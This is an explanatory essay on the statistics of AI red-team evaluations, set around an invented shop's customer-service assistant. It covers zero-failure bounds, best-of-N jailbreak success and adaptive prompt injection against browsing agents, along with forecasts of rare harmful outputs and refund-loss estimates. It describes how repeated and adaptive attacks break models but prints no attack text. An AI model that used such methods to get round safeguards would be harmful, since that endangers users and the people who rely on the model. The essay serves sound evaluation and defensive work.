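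A clean test is weaker evidence than it looks when failures are rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a tester who wants to know whether a model's failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. A benchmark of 520 prompts would come back clean 59 per cent of the time at the higher rate and 77 per cent at the lower, so a clean result does little to distinguish the two. With 3,000 prompts the figures are 5 and 22 per cent. A clean result is then better evidence, but even a model with the lower rate would usually fail at least once. A model would need a failure rate of about 1 in 28,500 to have a 90 per cent chance of a clean result on 3,000 prompts.

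Selecting test emails deliberately can be more efficient than testing more random ones. About 0.5 per cent of the shop's emails report a danger, so 3,000 random emails contain only about 15 such reports. If the assistant recognises all 15, it could still miss up to 18 per cent of danger reports, or 90 of the 500 that arrive in the busy month. If the shop instead collects 200 varied danger reports and the assistant recognises them all, it could miss up to 1.5 per cent, or about 8 of the 500. The 200 reports have to match real ones in language and wording, which is harder to arrange than random sampling.

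### When caution misleads

An upper bound on the failure rate is different from a forecast. After 3,000 trials without a failure, two standard neutral starting assumptions about the rate give average estimates of about 33 and 17 failures per 100,000 messages. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such neutral assumptions can give conflicting advice, and that upper bounds chosen out of caution may backfire in later decisions. It recommends using existing knowledge and considering the whole range of possible rates.

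The shop could run into this problem when comparing the assistant with its staff. Suppose long records show that staff make a certain mistake 50 times in 100,000 messages, and the assistant made none in 3,000. A manager who compares the staff's 50 with the assistant's upper bound of 100 per 100,000 will keep the staff, even though both average estimates favour the assistant. The manager has compared a typical figure for the staff with a pessimistic figure for the assistant.

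*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding upper bounds together makes an estimate even more pessimistic. Suppose the shop checks the same 3,000 replies for five kinds of failure and finds none. Each kind has an upper bound of 100 failures a month, and the five bounds add up to 500. But the test found no failures of any kind, so the upper bound for all five kinds together is still 100.

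### One attacker, many attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 2% and k = 50, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. The calculation is a useful warning that a 2 per cent attack success rate may not be reassuring, but it can be badly wrong as a forecast because a 2 per cent rate can arise in different ways.

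| How the 2% arises | 1 attempt | 50 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario falls 2% of the time | 2% | 64% | Almost 100% |
| Most scenarios are hard and a few are easy | 2% | 31% | 61% |
| 2% of scenarios always fall and the rest never do | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The middle row uses a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities, with parameters 0.2 and 9.8. In the last row, retries add nothing. Real tests can include scenarios where every attack fails. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), every wording failed at every position tried in five scenarios, so an attacker who always chose the best of those wordings could succeed in at most 75 per cent of scenarios. A different wording might still have worked in those five.

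Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned the middle row into a forecasting method. They make *n* attempts on each harmful request, fit a Beta distribution to the results, and predict the share of requests that will still be unbroken after *N* attempts:

share unbroken at N ≈ share unbroken at n × (n / N)^α

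The exponent α comes from the fit. If 40 per cent of requests survive 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20 per cent will survive 1,000. The researchers tested this on 159 requests, with 12 combinations of attack, model and grader. Their predictions for 1,000 attempts, based on the first 100, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. Using each request's own observed rate in the simple formula gave an average error of 12.04 points, because a request that survived the first 100 attempts has an estimated rate of zero and is therefore predicted to survive any number of attempts.

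They also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters had a lower success rate than a trained attack on the first attempt, but a higher one by the fifteenth. A tester who compares attacks on only one attempt may therefore prepare for the wrong attack.

All of this assumes that attempts are independent, but a capable attacker learns from each failure. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports tests on 1,024 tasks in which an attacker planted text for a browsing agent to read. The attacker started with a fixed text and could revise it, making up to 64 attempts in all. The third column applies the simple formula to the first-attempt rate.

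| Agent's model | Original text | Formula for 64 attempts | Observed within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95.41% |

The formula greatly overestimated how often attacks would succeed against Sonnet 5 and greatly underestimated it for the other two models. Sonnet 5 had the highest first-attempt rate and the lowest final rate, so the first-attempt rates did not predict even the order of the final ones. Success also depended on the attacker's aim. With GPT-5.5, attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded on 81 per cent of tasks, compared with 29 per cent for attacks that had to change something in an application. The shop should therefore test separately for wrong answers and wrongly paid refunds.

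Running the repeated attack is safer than calculating its success rate. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) uses a convenient measure, the attack resistance rate after *k* adaptive attempts, which is the share of scenarios in which none of the first *k* attempts succeeds. Reporting this rate for several values of *k* lets readers choose the one that fits the attacker they expect.

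A failed attack is informative only if it would have worked on a weaker system. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team of attackers breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If the team fails against a new model, the odds that it is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. In the earlier comparison between rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds as much. If the team broke 90 per cent of both kinds of model, its failure would not help to tell whether the new one was safe. The shop can check that its attack works on a weaker system by running it on an older version of the assistant with known weaknesses.

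### From 1,000 queries to 100,000

Some failures are too rare to appear in any practical test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate them from test queries that came close to causing one. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer once may have a small chance of getting a harmful one the next time. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. A tester can measure it by sampling many answers, or calculate the probability of one particular harmful text directly.

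The worst query in a larger set will usually be worse. Jones and colleagues found that this increase tends to follow a pattern. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. They then extend the line to estimate the score of the worst query in a larger set.

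In effect, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent of the worst probability by the same factor. Suppose the shop measures the chance that an email gets the assistant to reveal a stranger's address. In this invented case the factor is 0.75:

| Number of emails | Probability for the worst email |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 10⁻³, or 1 in 1,000 |
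| 10,000 (forecast) | 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or about 1 in 50 |

To estimate the risk for the whole month, the shop would also need to include the many emails with smaller probabilities. The chance of at least one disclosure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, with one term for each email. It can be high even if no single email is likely to cause a disclosure.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, with queries that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 per cent over a wider set of test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, while those from a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve were too low 72 per cent of the time. A developer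 would prefer a forecast that is too high to one that is too low, since a low forecast gives false reassurance.

The average error on the wider set was still a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72 per cent describe the same forecasts, the remaining forecasts must have missed by a factor of thousands. Many of those misses involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute difference was below 0.02. The typical error was only a factor of about 1.5 in a smaller experiment that sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a revealing keyword.

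The method assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same source, and that nobody adapts their queries to the model. The researchers extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. Going from 1,000 emails to the shop's 100,000 a month is within that range, but a service with billions of queries is well outside it.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made the elicitation probabilities cheaper to measure. They alter the model's internal calculations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the alteration. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to

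probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe model

If one answer in five from the unsafe version is harmful, and each of those is 2,000 times less likely under the real model, the estimate is 0.2 / 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The researchers could estimate probabilities of about that size from 500 samples. With 500 samples from the real model, a tester would see no harmful answers about 95 per cent of the time.

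They also showed that asking a question once can miss harmful answers. When asked 313 harmful questions once each, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of them. With 10,000 samples per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. Small changes in wording also had a large effect. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from another model, Phi-4, rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent in the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. An estimate for one wording can therefore be far too low for another, so the shop would have to measure many phrasings of each request.

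Angell and colleagues then used 30 per cent of 7,725 reworded questions to predict the worst risk among the other 70 per cent, with good results. This was a much smaller extrapolation than Jones and colleagues attempted. Because the questions were split at random, both groups probably contained rewordings of the same question, which makes the prediction easier than it would be for new topics.

The method requires the model's weights, as does a later alternative. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, but direct more of the sampling to half-written answers that look likely to end badly, judging by the model's internal activity. The shop has its assistant's weights and could use either method. A company that rents a model could only sample its answers repeatedly, which would cost much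 more.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes scoring such estimates with a penalty that stays finite when an estimator wrongly gives a probability of zero, and that can be set higher for underestimates than for overestimates. The paper targets probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which testers cannot check by ordinary sampling.

### The shop's estimate for a busy month

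With these tools the shop can estimate its exposure for a month with 100,000 messages, including 500 danger reports. The test results here are invented. For accidents, it multiplies each measured rate by the relevant traffic:

| Commitment | Test result | Expected failures | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies agree with the returns policy | 24 wrong in 3,000 random emails | 800 | 1,120 |
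| Danger reports reach a person | 2 missed in 200 collected reports | 5 | 16 |
| No customer sees another's order | None in 3,000 random emails | 17 to 33 | 100 |

The bounds account only for chance in which emails were selected for the test, not for differences between the test and real use. The best available guide to the effect of those differences is OpenAI's experience with replay, where forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5 and in one case by a factor of 21. A factor of 1.5 in either direction would put policy errors anywhere from about 530 to 1,200, a wider range than the statistical uncertainty.

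For attacks, multiplying by the number of messages makes no sense, because the danger comes from the few people who are trying to cause harm. The shop needs the number of attackers and the share who succeed:

successful attackers = number of attackers × share who succeed within *k* attempts

Suppose testers ran an adaptive search on 100 refund scenarios, and 2 had fallen after 10 attempts, 10 after 50 and 25 after 200. If each attacker's situation resembles a random scenario, the expected number of successful attackers in the month is:

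| Attackers in the month | 10 attempts each | 50 attempts each | 200 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 2 | 5 |
| 200 | 4 | 20 | 50 |

The highest figure is 1,250 times the lowest, but the test contributes little of this uncertainty. If attacks succeed in 10 out of 100 scenarios after 50 attempts, the true share is probably between 5 and 18 per cent, a factor of less than four. The rest comes from the number of attackers and how persistent they are, which no test before launch can measure. The shop knows even less about their skill. The columns are based on attackers as good as the testers, and a better attacker might do in 10 attempts what took the testers 200.

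The attackers may not act independently either. If one of them publishes a wording that always works, all 200 succeed, and the number of attempts no longer matters. The experts who reviewed FRAME suggested adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, since monitoring may catch an attacker who sends too many.

The shop can narrow the range a little by checking its records for how often people tried to cheat the human staff, although more people may try to cheat an assistant that never flags suspicious customers. If a successful attacker collects about $1,000 before staff notice, the table implies losses between $40 and $50,000, or $200,000 if all 200 attackers learn a wording that always works. A daily cap of $4,000 on total refunds would limit the month's loss to $120,000, but honest customers would have to wait for refunds on days when the assistant reaches the cap.

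The two estimates should stay separate. Adding 800 policy errors to two successful thieves gives an accurate total of 802 failures, but the total is useless because doubling the traffic would roughly double the errors and might not change the number of successful thieves.

### Deciding with a range

Before looking at the results, the shop should set a limit for each kind of failure. If the whole range lies below the limit, that failure is no reason to delay deployment. If the whole range lies above it, the shop has to change the assistant. If the limit falls inside the range, the right response depends on what would narrow the range.

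More testing would show whether the policy errors are within the shop's limit. The shop committed to at least 99 per cent correct replies, or at most 1,000 errors a month. It estimates 800 errors, but the upper bound is 1,120, which exceeds the limit. If it tests 10,000 emails and again finds 0.8 per cent wrong, the bound drops to about 960. The shop could then release the model with some confidence that policy errors will stay within the limit, provided the December emails resemble the ones it tested.

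For leaked orders, it is much easier to have the software restrict every order search to the customer who is writing, and then test that the restriction works, than to rely on trials to show that leaks are rare enough. If the shop will accept at most one leak a month, it would need about 300,000 trials without a leak to bring the bound down that far.

The shop needs a second safeguard for the danger reports that the assistant misses, because even five a month could lead to an injury. It could send every email containing words such as "smoke", "shock" or "burn" to a person, whatever the assistant decides. A word list that catches 90 per cent of all danger reports may catch a smaller share of the ones the assistant misses, because both are likely to miss the customer who writes that the kettle "bites". The shop therefore has to test the word list on the reports that the assistant missed.

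The estimate of attacks will still span a wide range, but the shop can work backward from the loss it can afford. If that is $5,000 a month, and a tenth of attackers who make 50 attempts each succeed and take $1,000 each, the shop can tolerate 50 such attackers a month. The managers then have to judge whether more than 50 is plausible, which is easier than estimating the number. If they think it is, they can lower the refund limit for the first month and count the attempts in the logs before raising it.
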